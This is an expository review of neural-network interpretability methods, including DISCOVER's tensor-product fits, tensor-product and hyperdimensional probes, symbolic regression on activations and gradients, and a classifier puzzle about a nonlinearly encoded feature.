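McCoy and colleagues introduced the DISCOVER method in 2019 to test whether activations follow such a formula, and the 2026 paper applies it to many more networks. The 2026 paper's running example is a network that reverses lists of one to six letters, so QMZ becomes ZMQ. An encoder reads the letters one by one and produces a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. All ten trained copies of the network reversed every test list correctly, so the 64 numbers must encode both the letters and their order.

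DISCOVER has three steps.

1. **Choose the fillers and roles.** The fillers here are the letters. The roles might be first, second, third and so on.
2. **Fit the formula.** Gradient descent finds a vector of 20 numbers for each letter and each role, along with W and b, that make the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's vector. The measure is the average squared difference.
3. **Replace the encoder.** For lists not used in the fit, researchers calculate h from the formula and give it to the network's own decoder. The approximation accuracy is the share of lists for which the decoder's entire output is correct.

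The formula computes activations from known symbols, so someone who has an activation but doesn't know the list can't use it. DISCOVER therefore tests a description of the encoding and does not itself decode anything. It resembles the reverse regression of Kutluozen and colleagues, which also predicts an activation, in that case from the properties of the input.

Approximation accuracy is scored differently, by what the decoder does with the formula's vector rather than by how much of the variance the formula explains. Zhang and McCoy measured both for recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. On average, the decoders gave the right output for 99.97% of the formula's vectors, although R² was only 0.94, so the 6% of the variance the formula didn't explain made almost no difference to the decoders' output.

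### Five ways to assign roles

The fillers in a list of letters are easy to identify, but there are several plausible ways to describe their positions. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. The table shows the roles each one assigns to the letters of QMZC.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Total roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
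| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters to the left and right of a letter. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify a letter's position by the letters on either side. The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it loses their order, just as adding up word vectors loses the order of words.

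For the networks that reversed lists, bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98% in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles did poorly. This fits the task, since the decoder has to begin with the last letter. The bag-of-words scheme also did poorly, as expected if the networks encode order.

McCoy and colleagues then tried three tasks with four architectures, using ten networks for each of the 12 combinations. The tasks were copying, reversing and interleaving a list of letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. The architectures were the recurrent network described above, a multilayer perceptron, a standard transformer, and a transformer whose decoder can read only the vector at the first position.

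They designed this last architecture because a standard transformer produces one vector per letter, and each vector may need to encode only its own letter. Limiting the decoder to one vector forces the encoder to store the whole list in that vector.

With bidirectional roles, the average approximation accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other, reversing with the restricted transformer. Results with the simpler schemes showed that the task affects the encoding. Left-to-right roles generally worked better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, and neither worked well for most of the interleaving networks.

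### Why more parameters do not explain the fit

The number of roles doesn't seem to explain why some schemes fit better than others. A formula with more roles has more vectors to adjust, so it might fit better regardless of how the network encodes lists. But the Wickelrole scheme, with 729 roles, did worse in every combination than the bidirectional scheme, with 21. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes also often had very different accuracies, despite having the same number of parameters.

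Wickelroles give a few lists, such as AAABAA and AABAAA, identical sets of filler-role pairs. The formula cannot distinguish these lists, which could lower the Wickelrole score. McCoy and colleagues doubt that this lowers it much, because Wickelroles scored fairly high for some networks, including the restricted transformers that reversed lists.

They also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The bag-of-words scheme worked at least reasonably well for every architecture on this task. Its failure on the other tasks therefore reflected the information those networks had to encode, not a general weakness of the scheme.

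Sorting also produced the poorest fits. The best scheme reached only 87.1% for the standard transformer and 93.5% for the recurrent network. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may follow the formula only roughly, or may use a richer set of roles than those tested.

### Filler-role pairs that the formula has not seen

High approximation accuracy does not show that a network builds its codes from reusable parts. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, each letter and each role can have its own entry, set to 1 with all the others 0. The tensor product of a letter and a role then contains a single 1, in a position unique to that pair. Multiplying by W can turn this product into any vector, independently of the other pairs. The formula then amounts to a list of unrelated vectors for "Q first", "Q second" and so on, which tensor products were supposed to avoid.

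McCoy and colleagues showed that this can happen by building two encoders. One combined random letter vectors and random role vectors in a tensor product representation. The other assigned an independent random vector to each letter-position pair and summed the vectors for the pairs in a list. They trained only the decoders, to copy lists from the encoders' vectors. DISCOVER approximated both encoders well, even though the second encoder's vectors for different pairs had no systematic relation to one another.

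To tell the two cases apart, McCoy and colleagues left certain letter-position pairs out of the examples used to fit the formula. The examples might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network combines a code for C with a code for third place, the formula can predict the vector for the missing pair. It can't do so if each pair has an unrelated vector, because the examples then contain no information about the vector for C in third place. The network's own training had included all the pairs.

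Guessing can do quite well on this test. Take the list AMCDQW, and suppose that "A first", "C third" and "D fourth" are new to the formula. A formula without systematic binding could place M, Q and W correctly and still encode that the list contains A, C and D somewhere. That leaves three letters for three free places, which can go together in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1/6. For n unseen pairs, the baseline is

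1/n!.

With one unseen pair, the baseline is 100%, because the remaining letter has only one free place. The test becomes informative with two unseen pairs, where the baseline is 50%, and is stricter with four, where the baseline is about 4%.

The formula generalized well to unseen pairs for the artificial encoder with tensor products and failed completely for the one with unrelated vectors. For the trained networks, average accuracy on lists with several unseen pairs was well above the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. In some combinations, accuracy stayed near 100% even with four unseen pairs, while in others it varied widely between runs.

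The formula failed for one combination, the standard transformer trained on interleaving. This is puzzling because the formula had been right on essentially every list that McCoy and colleagues used to choose its settings. Those lists tested B and E in new positions, whereas the final test used A, C, D and F, so the outcome may depend on which letters or positions are tested. The same test also failed for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI.

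A failure can come from the way the formula was fitted rather than from the network. For the restricted transformer on interleaving, the ordinary fit was right on 54% of lists with two unseen pairs, close to the baseline of 50%. McCoy and colleagues then added a penalty that encourages the fit to leave some dimensions of the filler and role vectors unused, which makes it harder to give each pair its own entry. Accuracy rose to 97% for the same network.

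These results seem to conflict with earlier findings that neural networks are bad at handling new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on a word like "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. One possible explanation is that training produces systematic codes only for the pairs that occur in it. In the DISCOVER experiments, the network had already been trained on the pairs that were new to the formula, so the results do not show how it would handle a pair absent from its training.

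### One formula behind several methods

If activations follow the tensor product formula, some other methods should work on them. Zhang and McCoy derive four of these from the formula: analogies between vectors, linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

Analogies are the simplest case. Changing the second number in a sequence from 1 to 5 always adds the same vector to the activation,

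W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂),

whatever the other numbers are. It follows that

[2 1 7] − [3 1 0] + [3 5 0] = [2 5 7].

In the recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, the activation closest to the result of such a calculation belonged to the correct sequence 99.2% of the time. The analogies worked at least as well when Zhang and McCoy calculated the added vector from the fitted formula instead of from the activations of two other sequences.

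The formula also gives a linear probe. To read the second number, one can subtract b, undo W as far as possible, unbind the second role and compare the result with the vector of each number. These steps combine into one set of linear weights, so no separate probe has to be trained. The formula also gives a counterpart to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because each filler-role pair contributes one direction, W(f ⊗ r), and an activation is the sum of a few of these directions. The probes and dictionaries that Zhang and McCoy built from the formula performed about as well as the standard ones.

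They also applied the formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with the subject, verb and object as roles. R² was above 0.90 for three models designed to produce sentence vectors and above 0.60 for three language models, where they used the activation at the full stop.

The derivations explain why the different methods can succeed on the same activations, but they do not show that the activations are tensor products. The analogy above would also hold if "1 in second place" and "5 in second place" had unrelated vectors, because the same terms would still cancel. A linear probe could also read those vectors if they were linearly independent. Generalization to unseen pairs of digit and position is therefore better evidence for systematic binding than successful analogies or probes.

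### Decoding a game board with tensor products

The formula can also be used as the design of a probe. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tried this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained in earlier work to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's input is only a list of moves, such as D3 and E3, but linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations with 99% accuracy.

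An ordinary set of linear probes has three directions for each of the 64 squares: one for "empty", one for "current player's piece" and one for "opponent's piece". That makes 192 directions of 512 numbers each, or 98,304 weights, and nothing in the probes' design connects "D3 is empty" with "D4 is empty".

Lee and colleagues instead treated the squares as roles and the three states as fillers. Their probe turns the activation into a table B with 52 rows and two columns. It then scores each possible state c of each square s by

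score(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c),

where r_s is a learned vector for the square and f_c a learned vector for the state. The same three state vectors serve all 64 squares. This probe also reached 99%, with 56,582 weights, or 57.5% as many as the linear probes.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the saving arose only because the 192 directions are redundant. They compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the closest approximation using fewer independent directions. At about the same size as the tensor product probe, the compressed probes reached 85%. They needed about one and a half times as many weights to reach 99%.

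This comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained directly for accuracy, whereas the compression was designed to preserve the old weights. The probe's table has 104 entries, so its directions span at most 104 dimensions. A linear probe trained under the same limit could do at least as well, but it would need more weights.

If the table has 64 rows, each square can have its own row, and the tensor product probe becomes another way of writing the linear probes. The unseen-pair test was designed to detect this same problem. Lee and colleagues therefore used 52 rows for most of their analysis and looked for structure in the learned square vectors.

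About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance in rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. Two baselines show how much of this pattern could arise without OthelloGPT.

- **Random boards:** a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured squares had an R² of 0.03. The design of the probe alone therefore produces almost none of the pattern.
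- **Random codes:** for real game positions, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. R² was 0.24, so the statistics of the game account for some of the pattern but not all of it.

Both baseline probes were 99% accurate on their own data. A tensor product probe could decode even the random codes, which have no systematic binding, so the accuracy of such a probe on OthelloGPT is not evidence that OthelloGPT combines separate codes for squares and states. The geometry of the square vectors does reflect something in OthelloGPT's activations, but generalization to unseen pairs would be stronger evidence for a particular formula.

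Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT uses tensor products. They also point out that the learned parts are not unique. Stretching or rotating the square vectors does not change any score if the map that produces B changes to compensate. The similarities between square vectors therefore depend partly on which of many equivalent solutions training finds.

### Translating activations into symbolic vectors

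The tensor product probe learns its own vectors for squares and states. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the symbolic code in advance and trains a network to translate activations into it. The code, a type of vector symbolic architecture, gives each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, each either 1 or −1. Random vectors this long are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they are hard to confuse.

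This code binds two concepts by multiplying their matching entries. With only four entries, "Mexico" might be (1, −1, 1, −1) and "peso" (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the bound vector (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying that by "Mexico" again returns "peso", because each entry of "Mexico" times itself is 1. To combine several pairs, the code adds their bound vectors and keeps only the sign of each entry. The tensor product of "Mexico" and "peso" is the full table of products between their entries, and the bound vector is its diagonal.

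Bronzini and colleagues trained their probe on analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso". It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the analogy without its last word.
2. The researchers take the activations at the final token from the second half of the model's layers, sort them into five clusters and add up the cluster averages.
3. A network with 55 to 71 million weights turns this sum into a symbolic vector. Its training target is the code for Denmark bound to krone plus Mexico bound to peso.
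4. Multiplying the output by the vector for "Mexico" should give the vector for "peso" plus some noise. The researchers find the answer by comparing the result with the vectors of known concepts.

For Llama 3.1-8B, the average cosine between the predicted and correct vectors was 0.89. This should be compared with about 0.5 rather than 0, because the probe scored about 0.5 on shuffled activations, where it gave almost the same output every time. The step that combines the bound vectors may explain this score. When two bound vectors disagree in an entry, their sum there is 0, which has no sign. If the code turns every 0 into −1, about three quarters of the target's entries will be −1, and a vector of all −1s will have a cosine of about 0.5 with the target.

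Bronzini and colleagues then tested the probe on the same pairs in a different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Across six language models, the probe's first answer was correct 83% of the time on average. With shuffled activations from Llama 3.1-8B, it was correct 8% of the time. For about half of the prompts, the correct word was not among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely next words. In 70% of these cases, the probe still recovered both "Mexico" and "peso", or their equivalents.

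Bronzini and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model encodes an answer it doesn't output. But as with the decoders that answer in words, the probe may have detected only "Mexico" and supplied the answer itself. Its training target always contained the correct word, whether or not the language model encoded it, and the test used pairs from the training data. The shuffling control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also makes "Mexico" unreadable.

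The test also tries several concepts for the unbinding step and chooses among them partly by comparing the results with the correct answer, which may raise the score. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how well their precautions limited learning by the probe. Leaving some countries and currencies out of the training data altogether would be a stronger precaution than changing the wording.

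The probe did much worse on numbers. It found no concept in 89.5% of analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", averaged over Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, compared with 1.0% of those about word endings, such as "agree" and "agreement". Bronzini and colleagues suggest that numerical analogies are rare in language models' training data. But the probe would also find nothing if the models had computed the answer and the probe had not learned to translate numbers.

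### Who chooses the structure?

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the fillers and roles. A method that requires someone to guess the structure first is of limited use when nobody knows a network's structure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own probe.

McCoy and colleagues reply that they chose this setting deliberately. They used tasks in which it is fairly clear what information a network encodes, so that they could concentrate on how the network encodes it. The roles do not always have to come from people, either. In 2020 Soulos and colleagues used a version of DISCOVER that learned its own.

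Several role schemes can also fit the same network, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. If a network encodes only each letter's position from the left, bidirectional roles will fit it perfectly, because the formula can give the same vector to all roles with the same left-hand position. A successful fit shows that the formula captures the information the decoder relies on, but the formula may include distinctions that the network does not encode. The reversing networks may be an example, since six right-to-left roles described them almost as well as 21 bidirectional ones.

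McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether any tensor product representation fits, not which one. They therefore did not look for the simplest adequate scheme, which would mean removing parts of the formula until its accuracy fell.

The binding operation is uncertain for a similar reason. With the right vectors and W, the formula can reproduce all the major vector symbolic architectures, including the entry-by-entry multiplication that Bronzini and colleagues use. DISCOVER will therefore succeed if a network uses any of them, but its success will not show which one. McCoy and colleagues say they are committed only to what these architectures share, which is that multiplication binds fillers to roles and addition combines the pairs. They do not claim that the networks calculate tensor products while producing their activations.

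The results bear on an old dispute in cognitive science. Some researchers hold that successful neural networks make symbols unnecessary, while others hold that such networks can succeed only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's intermediate position from 1988, that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. They cite DISCOVER's accuracy, which is usually high but not perfect. This is weak evidence by itself, because a network with an exact symbolic code would also score imperfectly if the researchers had chosen the wrong roles or fitted the formula badly.

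## Can activations be turned into an equation?

McCoy and colleagues had to propose fillers and roles before they could test them. In symbolic regression, researchers give a program some inputs, an output and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, division and sine, and the program itself searches for a short formula that turns the inputs into the output.

Most of these programs use a genetic algorithm. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how it works in PySR, an open-source program. PySR starts with several populations of formulas. It repeatedly compares a few formulas from one population, copies a good one and alters the copy, for example by changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign or swapping in part of another formula. A formula's complexity is the number of operations, constants and variables in it, so x + 2 has a complexity of 3. PySR returns a list,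 known as a Pareto front, of the most accurate formulas found at each level of complexity.

Longer formulas usually fit better, so researchers need a rule for choosing one from the list. A common rule is to take the formula with the highest

score = ln(error of the next simpler formula / error of this formula) / added complexity.

### Force laws inside a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, applied symbolic regression to activations. They simulated groups of four or eight particles interacting under a known law and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. For every pair of particles, one part of the network turns their masses, charges and positions into a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and a second part turns the total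 into an acceleration. The net force on a particle is likewise the sum of the forces from the others, so a message might encode a force.

Cranmer and colleagues searched for a formula for the message entry with the highest variance. The table shows part of the Pareto front for particles in two dimensions with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The horizontal and vertical parts of this force are proportional to Δx/r² and Δy/r², where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances. The mass of the particle that exerts the force is m₂. The scores are calculated from the published errors.

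| Complexity | Formula | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The formula with the highest score has the right form. It mixes Δx and Δy because the network can store the force in rotated or stretched coordinates. It also leaves out the mass of the particle that feels the force, although the simulated force depends on both masses. Tan and colleagues found the same omission when they repeated the experiment. They explain that such messages encode the acceleration each neighbour causes, which is the force divided by the receiving particle's mass.

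Symbolic regression on the raw data failed, returning a meaningless, poorly fitting formula for six particles. It had to find the formulas for the messages and for the second part of the network at the same time. If each formula has a billion candidates, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. Using the network to fit the formulas separately reduces this to two billion candidates.

The messages also had to be small or sparse. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. If N is the second part of the network and e₁ and e₂ are the messages from two neighbours, then

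N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂),

because the forces add up too. N is therefore linear. If a message has as many entries as the force, N can be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of a force. But if a message has 100 entries and the force has two, N ignores at least 98 dimensions of the message, which can then contain anything.

Cranmer and colleagues compared four kinds of message, using four force laws in two and three dimensions. The R² in the table measures how well a linear combination of the true force components fits the messages' most prominent entries.

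| Messages | R² with the true force | Laws recovered (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entries | 0.00–0.04 | 0 |
| As many entries as the force | 0.95–1.00 | 8 |
| 100 entries, penalty on their absolute values | 0.00–1.00 | 6 |
| 100 entries, penalty for differing from random noise | 0.19–0.88 | 4 |

The penalty on absolute values, which pushes most entries to zero, failed only for electric charges. In three dimensions its R² for charges was 0.002, yet that network predicted accelerations better than the other three, so accurate predictions don't guarantee readable messages. In Tan and colleagues' replication, two-entry messages again gave the right form for every law, but results for 100 entries were less stable. Without a penalty, half of the messages now gave the right form. The noise penalty succeeded for 1/r² but not 1/r, the reverse of the original result in two dimensions.

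Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known law, predicting the excess density around clumps of dark matter from neighbouring clumps. Their formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of clumps. On the clumps left out, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. Because the formula predicted these dense clumps more accurately than the network did, it can't accurately describe what the network computes for them. They had also refitted the formula's constants to the data instead of to the network.

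### When a neuron holds a transformed quantity

The messages were linear transformations of forces because of how the network was built. In most networks, a neuron can encode a quantity in a more distorted form. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes the neuron's value as

f(x) = φ(g(x)),

where g is a quantity with a short formula and φ is an unknown invertible function. Since φ is invertible, the neuron contains all the information about g. But a search that fits the neuron's values has to find φ as well, and φ may not have a short formula.

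Wetzel's remedy is to treat all functions that encode the same quantity as equivalent and to compare their gradients instead of their values. A function's gradient lists its derivatives with respect to each input and points in the direction in which the function increases fastest. By the chain rule,

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g.

At any given input, φ′(g) is a single number. If it is positive, it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so dividing each gradient by its length removes φ:

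∇f / |∇f| = ∇g / |∇g|.

Suppose a neuron holds f = exp(x² + y²). Its gradient is (2x, 2y) times exp(x² + y²), and the length of that gradient is 2√(x² + y²) times exp(x² + y²). The exponential cancels in the division, which leaves

(x, y) / √(x² + y²).

The gradient of g = x² + y² is (2x, 2y). Dividing it by its length, 2√(x² + y²), gives the same normalised gradient as the neuron's. At the point (0.6, 0.8), for example, the neuron's value is 2.72 and g is 1. Their gradients are about (3.26, 4.35) and (1.2, 1.6), and both become (0.6, 0.8) after normalisation. The wrong formula x² + 2y² has a normalised gradient of about (0.35, 0.94) at the same point.

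The full method has three steps.

1. **Choose a neuron.** In a classifier, this is usually the output neuron without its final sigmoid function, which is so flat at both ends that it nearly erases the gradient.
2. **Calculate its gradients.** For each example, researchers calculate the gradient with respect to the network's inputs and divide it by its length.
3. **Search for a formula.** A genetic algorithm looks for a short formula whose normalised gradients have the smallest average squared difference from the neuron's.

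The method cannot identify φ. In the example, √(x² + y²) would match as well as x² + y². If φ is decreasing, the search returns −g. Researchers can recover φ afterwards by plotting the neuron's value against g, which is much easier because φ has only one input. The method also cannot find functions of a single input, because their normalised gradient is always 1, −1 or 0.

Wetzel also argues that matching gradients prove that two functions encode the same quantity, but this needs an extra condition. Suppose g = x², and a neuron computes f, which is x² when x is positive and 2x² when x is negative. Their gradients always point the same way, but f is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, while g is 1 at both. The formula for g would leave out the difference between the neuron's responses to positive and negative x. This cannot happen if, for each value of g, the inputs with that value form one connected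 set.

### Formulas recovered from gradients

Wetzel tested the method on networks trained to separate two classes of points, with 1% noise in the data. PySR could use the four arithmetic operations and the sine and exponential functions in its search.

| Rule that separates the classes | Formula recovered |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², after squaring and rescaling |
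| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after squaring and rescaling |
| x₁ exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

In the last case, the search returned a subtraction instead of a division. Both formulas separate the classes in the same place, because a/b is greater than 1 exactly when a − b is greater than 0, as long as b is positive. The network learned only from the class labels and may well have encoded the difference, in which case the recovered formula is correct. Wetzel instead suggests that the search found an approximation to the division.

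Symbolic regression applied directly to the labels found three of the six rules. Even a formula that fits the labels may not describe the network, as a seventh experiment shows. In one class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product was enough to tell the classes apart. Symbolic regression on the labels found a formula containing only x₁x₂. Gradient matching returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which correlated strongly with the neuron's value, while neither product alone did.

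Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to networks trained without labels for the quantity of interest. One network received the position x and velocity v of a particle at different moments. It learned to give similar values to moments from the same trajectory and different values to moments from different trajectories. A particle's energy stays constant along its trajectory, so the network could solve the task by encoding energy. For a particle on a spring, gradient matching returned v² + x², which is twice the energy.

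The method found the expected quantity in all 12 experiments, apart from changes of sign or scale and small errors in constants. The largest problem had 16 inputs, the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix, and the answer was the sum of its diagonal. However, Patel and Wetzel already knew the answers and picked the formula on each Pareto front that best matched them. That formula was often, but not always, at the steepest drop in error, which is the only guide available when the answer is unknown.

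### Replacing transformer layers with formulas

Tan and colleagues' software library, SymTorch, automates the older approach of fitting values. It records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, runs PySR on them, and can replace that part with the resulting formulas. They tried this on the MLPs in three of the 28 layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

Each MLP receives 1,536 numbers, far too many for the search. Tan and colleagues therefore compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. PySR then found one formula for each of the eight outputs. Processing the three layers took seven to eight hours on a laptop chip.

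The modified model processed 5,281 tokens per second instead of 4,879, or 8.3% more. But its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, was higher, which means its predictions were worse.

| What happens in the three layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original MLPs | 10.62 |
| Original MLPs, with compressed inputs and outputs | 13.73 |
| Formulas, with compressed inputs and outputs | 13.76 |
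| MLPs replaced by functions that return their input | 17.59 |

Almost all of the damage came from the compression. The formulas reproduced the compressed MLPs well, but these are much easier to reproduce than the original MLPs. None of the four conditions replaced the MLPs with an ordinary linear regression on the same 32 numbers, so it is unclear how much the search for formulas contributed. The formulas are also hard to interpret because their variables are principal components rather than named quantities such as mass or distance. Tan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the method may not compete with other ways of speeding up models.

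### What limits the search

The search time grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and every output needs its own search. Cranmer and colleagues kept the number of variables small by choosing a network whose structure matched the problem and by supplying useful combinations such as r. Both choices require some knowledge of the answer. Gradient matching also misses information spread over several neurons, because it interprets one at a time. It needs inputs that can vary continuously, whereas a language model's input is a sequence of separate tokens.

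Noise makes it harder to choose among formulas, because a longer formula can lower the error by fitting the noise. Tan and colleagues ran PySR on a small Llama model's answers to arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but the selection rule picked a longer one. The formula chosen for adding two numbers included a sine. They attribute the extra terms to systematic errors by the model, but the terms could also come from fitting a few irregular mistakes. Gradients can also be noisy. Wetzel found that activation functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU, produce artefacts in them, and used a smoother function instead.

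If the search language lacks the right operation, the program may find a substitute that works only on the inputs it was given. In one of Patel and Wetzel's experiments, a formula on the Pareto front used exp(x²) in place of x² + x⁴/2. Subtracting 1 from exp(x²) makes the two comparable and doesn't affect gradients. At x = 0.5 the values are then 0.284 and 0.281, but at x = 2 they are 53.6 and 12. The exact formula was available in that search, but would not have been without powers or multiplication.

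Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, measured how badly such substitutes can extrapolate. They trained a network to predict the strength of a laser field from snapshots of atoms in a quantum simulator, then searched for formulas that reproduce its output. On snapshots like those in training, the formulas they report matched the network with an R² of 0.82 to 0.92. On one family of artificial snapshots, R² fell to between −5.9 and −7.1, far worse than always guessing the average. On another family, one formula nearly reversed the network's ranking of the snapshots (rank correlation −0.90), while a slightly longer one mostly preserved it (+0.90). Allowing more operations, such as division and exponentials, did not solve the problem.

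They had more success with a network that sorted snapshots into two classes. Formulas for its exact output again extrapolated unevenly, but a simple formula fitted only to the boundary between the classes agreed with the network on every artificial snapshot. The boundary, like a normalised gradient, does not depend on how the network stretches its output, so a formula for it has less to reproduce.

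## Do the methods agree on the same activations?

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of method on its own networks and targets, so a low score could mean either that the method missed the information or that the activations didn't contain it. Researchers can only tell which by running several methods on the same activations.

A fair comparison uses the same activations, target, test examples and measure for every method. It should also state what else each method receives, such as labels, the model's weights or the original text. Some of the earlier comparisons did not meet these conditions. For example, Li and colleagues' probe chose from at most ten labels, while the decoders had to produce a name.

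Even with all four things fixed, two methods can differ in more than one way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the logit lens with a small trained network f that corrects the same hidden state h before it reaches the same unembedding:

ĥ = h + f(h).

Both scores are the share of prompts for which the target token ranks first. The paper calls the difference the probe gap and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the correction is both trained and nonlinear, while the logit lens is neither, so a large gap could also come from a linear encoding that the logit lens misreads. In the earlier two-word example, a middle layer stored "cat" along the direction for "dog", and a rotation, which is linear, would have corrected the lens's output. Adding a tuned lens to the comparison would help separate the two explanations, because its correction is trained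 but linear.

### A feature that a linear probe misses

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* gave many people the same small text classifier to analyse. A frozen sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network turns these into eight yes-or-no predictions, one per feature: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. Several can apply at once, so "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a mention of food. Participants were told that after one layer seven features are linear and one is not, and had to work out which one and how the network represents it.

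The layer is the second hidden layer, which outputs 64 numbers after its ReLU. For each feature, one participant trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on these numbers. Both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven features. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987.

The participant then looked for a formula, starting with simple explanations.

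- **A combination of other labels:** "country" might be true when exactly one, both or at least one of two other features are true. None of the 63 combinations matched it more than 51.2% of the time.
- **A single cluster:** assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right 49.5% of the time.
- **The length of the activation:** texts that mention a country have shorter activations on average. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.79.
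- **A quadratic formula:** a weighted sum of the squares and products of the activation's eight main components, together with the components themselves, gave an AUC of 0.973.

The quadratic part of such a formula can always be written as a weighted sum of squared positions along perpendicular axes. One axis had a weight of −8.47, more than three times the next largest in magnitude. Because this weight is negative, the score for "country" falls as an activation moves away from zero along it in either direction. This axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944, and it had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction a linear probe found for "food".

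That suggested a much shorter formula,

(w_food · h)²,

where w_food is the direction for food and small values indicate a country. It had an AUC of 0.976, although the direction came from a probe for a different feature. A simplified version shows how one direction can store both features.

| Text mentions | Position along the food direction | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 2 | 4 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
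| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | 4 |

The sign of the position gives "food" and the square of the position gives "country". If the four cases are equally common, the position itself ranks a text with a country above one without in exactly half of all pairs, so its AUC for "country" is 0.5. Each of the four combinations occurred in 365 to 386 texts in the puzzle's data, so the two features were unrelated and the formula can't have worked by using "food" as a stand-in for "country".

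### Three descriptions of the same code

Other participants described the code differently. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* reports accuracies similar to those above for the two kinds of probe (0.43 and 0.96), but concludes that the network hides "country" as an XOR with "food". (The XOR of two statements is true when exactly one of them is.) This need not contradict the failed search for label combinations, because that search tested whether the other labels determine "country", whereas the XOR describes how to read the activation.

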